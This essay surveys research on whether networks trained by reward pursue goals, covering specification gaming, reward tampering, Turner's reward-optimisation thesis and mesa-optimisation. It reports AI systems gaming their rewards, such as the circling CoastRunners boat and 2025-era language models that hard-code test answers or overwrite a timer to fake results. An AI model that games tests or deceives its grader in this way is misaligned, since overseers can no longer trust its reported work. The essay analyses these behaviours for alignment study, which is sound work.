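# Whether neural networks trained by reward pursue strategies or only optimise locally

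## How training by reward works, and three questions hidden in the word "strategy"

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, with a number as its only feedback. Engineers have used it to train neural networks that play board games and video games, steer robots, control the plasma in fusion reactors and solve problems in mathematics and programming. The results range from superhuman play at Go to a simulated boat that drove in circles for points and never finished its race. People tend to say in both cases that the program found a strategy. That can mean that the network weighed consequences in pursuit of an aim, or only that training reinforced some moves that happened to score well. The way training works makes the two hard to tell apart.

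### Learning from a score

Training changes the policy, which is the mapping from what a network observes to the actions it takes. In a video game the observation might be the pixels on the screen, and the policy's output a probability for each button. One run of play from start to end, such as a single race, is an episode. At each step the game or simulator returns a reward, a number whose rule the designers have chosen. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, defines the return from step t as the sum of the rewards that follow:

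G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

Here r is the reward at each step, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts, and Murphy calls the agent (the program that acts) "myopic".

The method that matters most for what follows is the policy gradient. The network plays some episodes, drawing each action at random according to its own probabilities. The training software then shifts the network's parameters, the internal numbers that fix its behaviour, by a small amount for each action:

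θ ← θ + η (G_t − b) ∇ log π(a_t | s_t)

The symbol θ stands for all the parameters, and π(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took in situation s_t. The gradient ∇ gives the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely. The size of the step depends on η, a small constant, and on how the return compares with a baseline b, usually an estimate of the normal return from that situation. If the baseline is 10, a return of 13 makes the action somewhat more likely next time, and a return of 6 makes it somewhat less likely. Training repeats this update millions of times.

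In the formula, reward only multiplies a change to the parameters. In the standard set-up, the network never receives the reward as an input, and the policy runs without it after training ends. The formula also credits an action with all the reward that comes after it. Training can therefore strengthen an action that leads to reward a hundred steps later, whether or not anything inside the network represents that reward.

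The updates can strengthen only what the network tries, so training needs exploration, meaning some randomness in the choice of actions. Randomness at each step is a poor way to find long routes. If a reward lies at the end of 20 exact moves, with four choices at each, random play finds it about once in a trillion attempts. Designers get around this by rewarding intermediate progress, but a network can then earn reward without getting closer to the final goal. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, describes a 2021 competition on NetHack, a dungeon game that almost no program ever wins. A reward for winning alone would have given the programs nothing to learn from, so entrants commonly trained them on the game's score. Many high-scoring programs stayed in the early levels and killed monsters there.

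Small steps and limited exploration can leave training at a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves even though a very different policy would get more reward. Murphy notes that policy-gradient methods provably converge to a local optimum for many common kinds of policy. This does not guarantee that the optimum is a good one, though theorists have shown that some simple classes of problem have no bad local optima.

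All of this describes model-free training. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines model-free algorithms as those that look for good policies by trial and error alone, without trying to learn a model of the environment. Model-based methods first learn how the environment responds to actions, then use that knowledge to compute a policy or to search ahead through possible futures. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, combined neural networks with a search that its engineers wrote by hand, so the system as a whole clearly looks ahead. It is harder to tell whether a network without such code does. "Model-free" describes only the algorithm that trained the network, which may or may not have learned a model, or even a search procedure, in its parameters.

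### The boat in the lagoon

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the best-known example of a reward that didn't match the intended goal. The example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most players understand that the goal is to finish the race quickly, ideally ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The OpenAI researchers assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing, and they put the game into an internal benchmark for reinforcement learning on racing games.

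The boat found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets again and again, arriving each time just as they reappeared. It caught fire repeatedly, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally.

Dharna and colleagues point out that this depended heavily on the map. With the targets in slightly different places, or without the lagoon, the boat would probably not have gone in circles, and the same scoring rule could have looked sensible.

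### Three questions about one loop

Calling the loop a strategy runs together a question about training and two questions about the network that came out of it.

Did training search only near the policy it already had, and so settle for the nearest behaviour that earned reward? Circling scored more points than finishing, so the learner was not missing a higher score on the intended route. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, an article from DeepMind, go further and say that the rewards for hitting targets changed the optimal policy to going in circles. That is plausible, but the published scores show only that the loop beat human players and normal completion, and a still better loop may exist. Clark and Amodei also did not name the training algorithm, so nobody can tell from their account how widely it searched.

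Does the trained network look ahead when it steers? The boat reached the targets just as they reappeared, but a network could do that with or without predicting their return. Early in training, the boat would have driven many rough circles, and those that took about as long as the targets needed to reappear would have earned more points. The updates would then have strengthened whatever steering produced those circles. To arrive on time, the trained network needs only rules such as "with the shore at this angle, turn left". A rule like this, which picks an action from present features without working out what will follow, is called a heuristic.

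The same ambiguity is more striking in a case from the computer game StarCraft II. Researchers rewarded a team of networks for damaging enemy units and their shields, which some units can regrow. According to Dharna and colleagues, the trained policies let these units recover instead of finishing them off, then attacked again for more reward. Policy updates credit an action with later rewards, so training would favour holding fire, which looks like foresight, even in a network that represented nothing about the future.

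If the network does aim at something, is it the reward, the task or a stand-in for one of them? *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) retells the CoastRunners story and says that the boat kept setting itself on fire as long as it obtained "its goal, which was the high score". That may be right, but the behaviour fits several other descriptions equally well. The network might aim at knocking over targets, which always raised the score during training, or at staying in the lagoon. It might also have no aim, only steering habits. The loop is evidence against the idea that the network was competently trying to finish the race, but it doesn't show which of the other descriptions is right, because all of them would produce the same circle in that lagoon.

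Some of the confusion comes from textbook language. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* states that a reward signal "defines the goal of the agent". This is a fine way to set up a problem, because the reward fixes how the designers will judge a policy. But anyone who reads it as a claim about what happens inside a trained network is using a definition to settle an empirical question.

Experiments could have helped show whether the boat was using foresight. Researchers could change how long the targets take to reappear and see whether the boat adjusts at once, before any further training. They could also leave the targets in place but award the points for something else. A quick adjustment still would not prove foresight, since a boat with the simple rule "steer towards any visible target" would adjust too. For that reason, researchers have also looked inside networks, for instance by searching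 for plans in networks that learned the puzzle game Sokoban. Clark and Amodei reported no such tests on the boat.

### What "local" can mean

Critics who say that reinforcement learning "only optimises locally" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

The most literal sense concerns the network's parameters, which each update changes only slightly. Behaviour does not necessarily change as gradually. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) tested a related question using a small boat race played on a grid. A proxy reward pays 3 points each time the boat enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction, while the true measure is net clockwise progress. The researchers trained ten small networks on the true measure, and all ten followed the track. They then moved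 each network's parameters in small steps, choosing directions that changed its behaviour as much as possible while keeping the proxy reward roughly the same. Three of the ten ended up stepping on and off a single arrow tile, making no net progress. Because the researchers deliberately searched for different behaviour, the result does not show that ordinary training would have led there, only that networks that follow the track and networks that exploit the reward can be close together in parameter space.

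"Local" can also mean short-sighted in time. The discount factor, γ, can make the objective itself short-sighted. Imagine a race that pays 100 points at the finish, 200 steps away, and a loop that pays 1 point every 5 steps. Over 200 steps the loop yields only 40 points. But with γ at 0.99, the finish is worth about 13 points from the starting line and the loop about 17, so even a perfect optimiser would circle. With γ at 0.999, the finish is worth about 82 and the loop about 36, so it would finish the race. How far ahead the objective counts rewards is separate from how far ahead the network itself calculates. Training on a far-sighted objective can produce a network that acts purely on reflex, because later rewards have already shaped its responses during training.

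Finally, a policy can be local in the sense that its rules work only in familiar situations. Training scores are a poor guide to whether a policy is local in this way. Huang and colleagues also worked with simulated flies that find the source of a smell in moving air. Starting from one trained network, they reached a nearby one that did the task about as well by sliding along the edge of the plume instead of surging straight into it, as the original did. The new network outperformed the original when the smell was sparse or the wind changed direction.

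### Gaming the task and tampering with the reward

The boat is a case of specification gaming, which Krakovna and colleagues define as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Their opening example is a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers mistakenly specified the reward as the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm earned that reward by flipping the block over, which raised the face without stacking the block.

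Reward tampering means interfering with the process that computes the reward, or with its inputs. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, built a small example in which a simulated agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent also has three "needs" that grow over time, and it earns extra reward for relieving them, for instance by picking up the key. Metoyer then added a button that sets all three needs to zero, so the agent can earn the reward for relief without doing any of the activities. Pressing the button is tampering because it overwrites the numbers used to compute the reward, whereas dropping the key and picking it up again for more relief would count as gaming.

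Training produced an agent that solved the task in 71 of 80 runs without the button, but in only 2 of 80 with it. Metoyer's calculations show that solving the task still earned more reward than pressing the button alone, which rules out the explanation that the networks rationally gave up on the door for an easier source of reward. An episode that does not solve the task can earn at most 0.75, however often the agent presses the button, while on each of 200 sampled layouts a route that pressed once or twice and still reached the goal earned at least 1.46. The policies also stayed close to random, which would be unlikely if the agents had learned to pursue the button. When each press carried a penalty of 0.1, the agents solved the task in every run. Training with the unpenalised button therefore stopped well short of the best available policy, although Metoyer did not show that it had reached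 a local optimum in the strict sense.

The CoastRunners loop, by contrast, scored more points than the intended route. The distinction between gaming a task and tampering with a reward therefore concerns where a network's reward came from, not how well training searched or what, if anything, the network is pursuing.

### Four views

Researchers who accept all of these facts still disagree about what training by reward tends to produce. One group holds that reward strengthens whatever computations preceded it, so a network ends up with something like habits and need not seek reward. Others expect training on hard and varied tasks to favour networks that carry out their own search for actions that score well on an internal objective, which may differ from the reward. A third group expects capable models to learn how people score them and aim at the reward itself, because doing so earns high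 reward across many different tasks. A fourth group treats "goal-directed" as a description that observers apply to a system when it helps predict the system's behaviour, and looks for ways to measure how well the description fits.

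## The view that reward builds habits and is not what the network is after

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner (2022) argues that reward shapes a network's habits during training, and that the resulting network need not pursue reward at all. Turner calls it a mistake to think that trained agents try to maximise their reward, a view that many in the field hold and that Turner still held after writing a doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning. The argument concerns policy-gradient training, though Turner stated that limit only in a note added in 2023, after critics had raised methods it doesn't fit.

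### The pizza example

Turner imagines a person who goes for pizza with friends after work. The first bite releases reward in the brain, and the brain's learning process makes the thoughts and decisions that led to it more likely to recur in similar situations. Those might include the thought that it will be fun to see friends, the knowledge that the pizza shop is nearby, and the habit of taking out a wallet after ordering. None of them is about reward, so the person gets better at having pizza with friends without coming to want reward itself.

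Suppose the person had been thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding". Learning would strengthen that thought too, and after enough such meals the person might start choosing things because they are rewarding. Turner accepts that this could produce someone who cares about reward above all else, but argues that the most direct route to that outcome begins with someone who already acts on thoughts about reward.

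The same reasoning applies to a robot whose trainers press a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press causes an update that strengthens rules such as "if there is rubbish in the centre of view, grab it". Turner sees no reason why the robot would seize the button if it later learned that the button causes these updates, because training has never strengthened a decision made for the sake of an update. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", since hardly anyone would assume that a robot wants to have its cognition updated.

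Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. If it could have either a pizza or the reward that normally comes from eating one, such an agent would choose the reward. The definition concerns choices, so an agent can meet it without representing reward internally or searching for ways to get it.

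Turner first wrote that reward strengthens the computations that came before it, and many people still summarise the view that way. In November 2022 Turner withdrew this as a general description and wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. The correction matters because, under the policy-gradient formula, making an action more likely can involve changing parts of the network that had no role in choosing it. For example, a connection of strength zero from an active unit to the output for "grab" contributes nothing to the grab, but a good return will still strengthen it.

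If that unit happens to carry a prediction of reward, the update has begun to tie the prediction to the action. Turner's essay mentions this possibility but treats it as only one of many directions that learning could take. That is fair, because the same update also strengthens connections from other active units. But as long as a network makes predictions of reward, training can give them influence over its actions, even if the network doesn't yet act on them.

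### Ringer's dogs

Sam Ringer, another alignment researcher (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their designers intend), put Turner's point more bluntly, saying that models do not "get" reward. People often compare reinforcement learning to training a dog with biscuits. Ringer instead compares it to asking a hundred dogs to sit, breeding the ones that do and killing the rest. After enough generations the dogs sit on command, although none has ever had a biscuit. Likewise, a network in the standard set-up never receives the reward, which only the training software uses. Ringer concluded that training may produce a network that pursues goals, but that nobody should assume it does.

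Ringer's argument is a good correction to the idea that a network must want reward because someone hands it out, but it describes policy gradients less well. They change one network in small steps rather than choosing among a hundred finished ones, so they can stop at a local optimum. Readers also pointed out that a dog's brain doesn't receive the biscuit either. The tongue and nose send signals, and the brain's chemistry then changes its connections, much as an update changes a network's parameters. Dogs still come to want biscuits, so we can't tell what a network ends up wanting from the fact that reward acts on it from outside.

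In the comments on Turner's essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested that it would be clearer to distinguish the learning algorithm's optimisation target from the policy's. Policy-gradient algorithms adjust parameters to raise expected reward, so reward is the algorithm's target. What the policy aims at, if anything, is a separate question. Stated in these terms, part of Turner's thesis is correct and needs no experiment to establish it. Evan Hubinger and Chris van Merwijk replied that their 2019 paper with colleagues on learned optimisation had already relied on the same distinction.

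### Would training ever reach a reward-seeker?

Turner also predicts that reward will not become the main thing a trained network values, and this needs more support than a distinction between two targets. Several theorems seem to count against it, because they show that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning finds the policy with the highest possible reward. Value iteration, one method they cover, repeatedly passes the value of each situation back to the situations that lead to it. Turner writes that if a drug on the far side of the world gave enormous reward, value iteration would eventually send the agent there to take it. But these guarantees depend on the agent trying every action, and an AI that did so in the real world would soon destroy itself.

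Another objection is that training selects for high reward, so it must select for networks that seek reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects as much as seeking reward. Evolution selected for leaving many descendants, yet most people do not organise their lives around that. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that a network which understands the world well will tend to score higher by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to do the task. This argument is central to the view that trained models come to aim at reward.

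Turner also suggests that a capable network would protect the aims it already has. A robot that cares about clearing rubbish could foresee that pressing its own reward button would make it care about pressing buttons instead, so it would leave the button alone. Daniel Filan, another researcher, had doubts about a similar argument. He argued that training on complicated tasks rewards trying new things, and that this habit should push a network towards whatever earns the most reward. Turner replied that the habit would probably become more selective, as a person can be curious about mathematics without being curious about a life of crime. The claim that networks would protect their aims is the most speculative part of the case. It assumes a network that already has a stable aim, understands its own training and acts to keep training from changing that aim, so it does little to explain how networks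 acquire aims in the first place.

Wei Dai and Quintin Pope debated whether training itself would push a network to seek reward. Dai imagined a curious network that receives its reward as an input. It might notice that its actions change the reward and consider trying to increase it. Even if it decided not to, Dai argued, a small parameter change that reversed the decision would increase expected reward, so training would push the network towards that change. Pope, whose conversations with Turner had shaped the original essay, replied that the learning algorithm could not find that change. If the network never decides to pursue reward, there is no such decision for an update to strengthen.

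Pope is right about options that a network never tries. His reply is weaker when the network occasionally tries them by chance, because updates can reinforce even a few successes. How often that happens will vary a lot between systems. A cleaning robot might never touch its reward button during training, while a language model could try flattering its grader in almost any episode.

### Search and meta-learning

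Turner's most persistent critic has been the pseudonymous writer gwern, who objected that many systems plainly do optimise reward, such as a program that searches through future moves and picks the sequence with the best final result. Turner agreed that searches that work directly on reward do optimise it, and said the original essay should have been clearer about its scope.

Turner and gwern continued to disagree about AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, which learned by playing against itself. Its search relies on a neural network's estimates of how promising each position is. Turner held that the whole system might therefore pursue whatever those estimates track, such as capturing pieces, and not reward. gwern answered that a long enough search reaches finished games, where the program uses the real result and errors in the estimates stop mattering. Programs of this kind were known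 for giving up pieces or territory when ahead to make a win more certain, because their reward depended on winning and not on the margin. gwern is right about a search of unlimited length, but during most of a real game the search stops long before the end and relies on the estimates. Turner thinks the answer probably depends on how much of the computation comes from search while the program is running. A search through the rules of Go can only maximise the result of the game, and could never tamper with its reward, because no move alters how the result is recorded.

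gwern's other objection is aimed at policy-gradient training itself. Such training can produce a network that contains a second learning process, and this inner process may optimise reward even if the outer one only strengthens actions. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn. gwern's example has two levers, one of which pays. Train a simple network with no inputs, and it learns to pull the left lever. If the payments then swap, it goes on pulling left until further training changes its parameters. But suppose the network has a memory, sees the reward after each pull, and has trained on many such swaps. After a swap it will pull the wrong lever a few times and then change over, with its parameters frozen.

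Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues at DeepMind had already built networks like this in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016). They used a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, and gave it its previous action and reward as inputs. In each episode the network made 100 pulls, choosing between two levers with different probabilities of giving a reward, and the researchers drew new probabilities for the next episode. After 20,000 episodes they froze the parameters and tested the network on 300 new problems. Averaged over the best five of a hundred training settings, it lost less reward than two standard algorithms for such problems, but more than the theoretically optimal method. Without the reward input, it did no better than chance.

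In a version with eleven levers, the learned procedure gave up some expected immediate reward for a larger total. One lever gave 5 points and nine gave 1. The eleventh never gave more than 1, but the exact amount indicated which lever gave 5. Episodes lasted five pulls. The trained network used its first pull on the informative lever and the other four on the best one, averaging about 20.5 points. Trying the ordinary levers one by one until finding the best would average 11.

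The team also used a task that neuroscientists designed to separate habit from planning. In simplified form, the learner chooses between two doors that lead to two rooms. Door A leads to room 1 three times in four and to room 2 otherwise, and door B does the reverse. One of the rooms usually gives a reward. If door A happens to lead to room 2 and the learner is rewarded there, a learner that relies on habit will repeat A, because reward followed it. A learner that uses its knowledge of the layout will switch to B, which leads to room 2 more often. The network behaved like the second learner, although it was trained with a model-free method. Wang and colleagues caution that the pattern has other interpretations, and one is easy to construct. A network could learn the rule "after a reward in room 2, choose B", which produces the same behaviour without planning.

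These experiments rule out the strong claim that policy gradients can produce only fixed habits that ignore reward, because the frozen networks needed the reward signal to do anything useful. But it is hard to say whether they were reward optimizers in Turner's sense, because seeking reward and completing the task never conflict when the whole task is to collect reward. The result also depends on the researchers giving the network its reward as an input. The standard set-up does not do this, although a language model that runs tests on its own code receives something similar.

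gwern went further and said that Turner's thesis covers only a narrow and largely obsolete class of systems, and that language models do optimise reward. Meta-learning shows that this is possible, not that it has happened. gwern had also pointed out that training can replace costly planning with a cheap rule, such as switching levers after several failures in a row. Seeing a network adapt quickly is therefore not enough to show which of the two is at work inside it.

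### Does cheating on tests refute the thesis?

By 2025 language models were often cheating on programming tasks, for instance by writing in the expected answers to tests instead of writing a working function. People asked Turner whether this refuted the 2022 essay. Turner (2025), in *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, replied that the common term "reward hacking" conflates specification gaming, as in the boat race, with reward optimisation, where a model tries to raise the reward for its own sake, whether by tampering with the signal or by picking actions because they maximise it. Turner's thesis was about reward optimisation, and nearly everything people had observed was specification gaming. In the one experiment Turner cites on tampering, a model almost never altered its own reward.

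Turner is right that a model can hard-code test answers out of habit, because similar shortcuts scored well in training. But the 2022 definition of a reward optimizer does not mention tampering with the reward signal. A model that passes the tests and leaves the function broken gets reward without completing the task. If it reliably preferred that to a correct solution that earned nothing, it would count as a reward optimizer even without tampering with that signal. Specification gaming is therefore some evidence against the thesis, though weak.

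The follow-up concedes that nobody had a reliable way to tell why a model acts as it does. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" in its reasoning might be imitating text about AI, using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, pursuing reward as a means to something else, or valuing it for its own sake. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tries to address this problem by giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what its grader prefers.

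Some readers of the follow-up thought the distinction mattered less than Turner supposed. One argued that models such as OpenAI's o3 already optimise reward in a weak sense, because they look for ways to "solve the task" that training never specifically rewarded, and they count a task as solved by a standard closer to the reward than to what people intended. Another reader asked what anyone should do differently if a model sought reward in the stronger sense. The reply was that developers would then worry less about whether training had given the model an unintended aim, and more about securing the reward process.

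The follow-up also withdraws one of Turner's arguments. Turner had reasoned that reward-seeking could become a network's main goal only if it took hold early in reinforcement learning, when the network would know nothing about reward. This is plausible for a network that starts from random parameters and learns to steer a boat, but it fails for language models, which have already learned to predict text about reward and about AI systems that pursue it. Reinforcement learning can then strengthen a concept the model already has. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than in 2022, partly for this reason and partly because models may imitate the stereotype of an AI that is always after reward.

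Three claims remain from the original thesis. The first, that reward is not by definition a trained network's goal, follows from how the updates work and would hold even if every language model turned out to seek reward. The second, Turner's claim that realistic reward functions do not represent goals, depends on how designers use them. A designer who gives a bonus for each step towards a door need not value the steps, but a point for winning at Go comes close to stating the goal. Hubinger objected that designers often do build reward functions as objectives. The third claim, that training will not produce networks that mainly pursue reward, is empirical, and Turner has stated what would refute it.

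Turner predicts that nobody will publish a credible result showing a system that meets three conditions. Given a clear choice between completing a task and getting more reward without completing it, the system must prefer the reward over 70 percent of the time, across varied tasks. This preference must come from ordinary reinforcement learning, not from instructions or examples that teach the system to maximise reward. The system must also try to influence the reward signal, for instance by changing stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

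That last condition could cause disputes. One reader of the follow-up cited a model that was supposed to speed up a program but instead overwrote the timer to show zero. Another thought the timer was an input to the reward calculation, like a camera, and not part of the calculation. Faking test results is a similar case, since it is an unintended way to finish the task and also deceives the process that assigns the reward.

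Turner's second prediction is harder to refute. It fails only if such a system appears and good evidence shows that the behaviour did not come from imitating what people have written about AI. Researchers could show this by reproducing the result in a model trained on no text about AI, by removing the stereotype of the misbehaving AI from a model and finding that the preference remains, or by tracing the preference to reinforcement learning alone.

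## The view that training produces networks that search for themselves

Besides fixed responses, reward could strengthen a habit of considering several possible actions, predicting the result of each and taking the best. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) that training might produce networks that work this way, especially on varied tasks. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser.

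In their terms, a system is an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Training meets this definition because it searches through possible parameters for those that earn more reward. A mesa-optimiser is a trained network that also meets the definition. The prefix "mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", since the network sits one level below the training process.

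The definition concerns the algorithm inside a system, so good results are not enough to satisfy it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the only search happened when someone designed the cap. A network that adapts while running, as the lever-pulling networks did, qualifies only if it also compares candidates.

The objective inside a mesa-optimiser can differ from the reward, because training selects only for what the network does. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose internal objective is the number of times it has swept a dusty floor. It cleans well in training, but later finds a way to scatter the dust again and does so to have more to sweep. A robot with only the habit of sweeping when it sees dust would not do this unless training had happened to reward scattering. A network that searches can therefore do competent and harmful things that training never reinforced,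 which is why Hubinger and colleagues treat the question as one of safety.

### Why variety could favour search

Finding a good policy takes selection, which Hubinger and colleagues measure in bits. Each bit halves the set of candidates, so picking one route out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. Training can do all of this selection in advance and store the result, or it can build a network that does some of it when it runs.

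Suppose training has P bits to spend on an environment with N different situations, each of which needs its own policy. Building a network that can do x bits of search costs f(x). Training must spread what is left over all N situations, but the network can put its x bits into whichever situation it faces. The total for each situation is then:

(P − f(x)) / N + x

The paper doesn't specify f. If P is 10,000 and f(x) is √x, search adds almost nothing with two situations, since the best choice of x gives 5,000.5 bits for each, against 5,000 without search. With 100 situations, the best choice gives 125 bits instead of 100. With 1,000, the best choice is to put all of P into the ability to search, which gives 100 bits instead of 10.

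This result depends heavily on the assumption that every situation needs a completely different policy, which is not true of most tasks. In chess, the rule of castling early helps in thousands of positions, so the training that goes into it is not divided among them. Variety favours search only to the extent that good rules fail to carry over between situations. Hubinger and colleagues describe their model as a toy and admit that N is vague.

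The formula also assumes that training finds the best value of x. In practice, training changes the network in small steps, and a partly developed search may be useless. A network that can list possible moves but cannot yet evaluate them plays no better than one that cannot list them. The paper calls this problem reachability. Training will find a searching network only if a path of mostly rising reward leads to it.

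### Compact programs and limited computation

Hubinger and colleagues also argue that search is compact. A network could get through one long maze by storing every turn, but a general program for solving mazes would take less space. A training process strongly biased towards short descriptions might therefore find the general program even if the network were trained on only one maze.

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov (2022) replied that the shortest program often needs more computation than a network has. Bogosort, an extreme example, shuffles a list at random until it happens to be in order. It is about as short as a sorting program can be, but it needs 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten items. Human programmers like short programs because they save the programmers' own time. A neural network, however, has a fixed amount of computation for each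 action, perhaps 50 steps in sequence, and training selects for parameters that make the best use of it. Any computation used to compare candidates is unavailable for improving the first guess.

This is a strong objection to the maze example. A network that has 50 steps to output a path cannot search a maze if the search takes thousands of steps, though it may have plenty of room to store the turns.

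One reader answered that simplicity matters in another way, because simple behaviours correspond to more parameter settings, so training from a random start is more likely to end at one. Vendrov thought that training favours functions that are small in a mathematical sense, which is different from having a short description. Neither settled which kind of simplicity matters in realistic networks, and Vendrov's essay concedes that nobody really knows what sort of programs training selects for.

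Vendrov makes an exception for tasks with few regularities, such as mazes that change every time. No shortcut beats search there, so a preference for simplicity could favour search. Sokoban comes close to this case because it has many different levels, which makes it a natural place to look for learned planning.

The objection is also weaker for systems that can vary how long they compute. Language models that write out their reasoning can take far more steps on a hard problem than on an easy one. They can also write down an idea, reject it and try another. Hubinger and colleagues had already said that being able to save and recall intermediate results favours search. Vendrov's argument therefore applies best to a single pass through a network.

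Part of the disagreement was about the word "search". John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, used it for any general method that takes in a problem and returns a good solution, including human reasoning by analogy, which considers few candidates directly. Vendrov reserved it for methods that evaluate many candidates before choosing one. A network that went almost straight to a good plan for any goal would count as search under Wentworth's definition but hardly under Vendrov's, so the two could agree on how the network worked and still disagree about whether training had produced search.

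Stored rules should clearly work better than search in some cases, and Hubinger and colleagues name several. Simple rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly. A table with a separate answer for each input can never search. Training that penalises computing time favours answers worked out in advance. A search written by engineers, like AlphaGo's, reduces the benefit of the network learning its own. By the same reasoning, search would add little for a boat that circles one lagoon and keeps hitting the same three targets.

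### Steering without comparing

Abram Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, objected that the definition of a mesa-optimiser leaves out much of what people mean by optimisation. Demski distinguishes two kinds of optimisation, selection and control. Selection, such as training a network, tries out or evaluates a number of candidates, and only the final choice matters. Control steers a single course of events, so every action counts because none can be taken back. A thermostat is a controller because it compares the temperature with a target and turns the heating on or off, without considering other heating schedules.

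Selection and control can be combined. A chess program is a controller because it has to play each game once, move by move, but it chooses its moves by selecting from the many lines of play it examines. Demski says that putting a search inside a controller is the best way we know to build a powerful one, though it isn't the only way.

A guided missile could have a simple model of its target's motion and an explicit objective without searching. Suppose the target crosses the missile's line of sight at 200 metres per second and the missile flies at 400. To hit the target, the missile must match the target's sideways speed, so the sine of the angle between its heading and the line of sight must be 200/400, which gives an angle of 30 degrees. The missile acts on a prediction of where its heading will lead, but it is not an optimiser by the 2019 definition because it calculates that heading directly,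 without comparing alternatives.

Demski suggested that training might produce "mesa-controllers", which have a world model and an objective but do not search. They would matter for safety too, because a method that prevented mesa-optimisers by limiting computation might not prevent mesa-controllers. One of Hubinger's co-authors endorsed the distinction and gave a reason for having concentrated on search. Given an input very different from those in training, a network that searches will still pick something that scores well on its objective, while a controller seems more likely to stop working. The co-author had little confidence in this argument, and pointed out that any damage ultimately comes from a network's behaviour.

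They disagreed about what control systems can do without search. The co-author would have been surprised if simple functions were enough for a missile that had to choose its own target and evade countermeasures. But the co-author doubted that AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which played the complex video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 very well, had learned to search internally. Those systems are a good reason not to infer search from skill, though neither side offered evidence about their internal workings.

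Real networks may also fall between the two. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* compares them to a chess grandmaster who has one second to choose a move. The grandmaster relies on rules of thumb, but years of slower calculation shaped those rules. On this view, researchers should expect a messy collection of heuristics with some search-like abilities, which is hard to capture in a yes-or-no definition.

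### Recovering a world model from choices

The missile needs a model of its target, though it does not search. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of its environment, however it was trained. By a model they mean the transition probabilities, which are how likely each next situation is given the current situation and the agent's action.

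The theorem assumes a finite environment whose rules do not change, where the agent sees everything and can get from any situation to any other. The agent chooses its actions deterministically, based on a goal and the history so far. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as cleaning the kitchen, then cleaning the living room, then returning to the charger. It can also be met by completing either of two sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

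The agent must also be competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. If the best policy achieves a goal 80 percent of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.25 must achieve it at least 60 percent of the time.

Suppose a robot is on an icy floor, and its attempts to move forward from one square succeed with probability 0.7. An experimenter who does not know this number can work it out by giving the robot a choice of two goals. One goal is that at most r of its next 10 attempts from that square succeed, and the other is that more than r do. The robot commits to a goal with its first move, say left for the first and right for the second, and then returns to the square for each attempt.

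When r is 6, the chance of more than 6 successes is 65 percent, so a perfect agent goes right. When r is 7, the chance of at most 7 successes is 62 percent, so it goes left. From the switch at 7 out of 10, the experimenter can infer that the probability is close to 0.7. Repeating this for every situation and action gives the experimenter the whole transition model without looking inside the agent.

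Less competent agents give blurrier answers. With r at 7, a robot with a failure rate of 0.4 could still go right, since a 38 percent chance of success is more than 60 percent of the best available 62. Its switch might then come at 8. More attempts make the answer sharper, because 100 attempts can separate probabilities that 10 cannot. Richens and colleagues prove that if the true probability is P, the estimate is off by at most:

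√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a probability of one half, the error is at most 0.1 for a perfect agent at depth 51 and at most 0.05 at depth 201. An agent that achieves only a quarter of the best possible success rate at depth 201 also has an error of at most 0.1, so even a fairly poor agent must hold accurate information if it can handle long enough goals. Rare events are an exception. If something happens 1 percent of the time, the possible error at depth 201 is also about 1 percentage point, so the agent need not know whether it happens at all.

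The proof requires competence only at a small set of goals like the robot's, not at every goal of depth n. This makes the result stronger but also less surprising, because giving the agent those goals is almost the same as asking it for the probability directly. An agent that reliably chooses the likelier option must have that information in some form.

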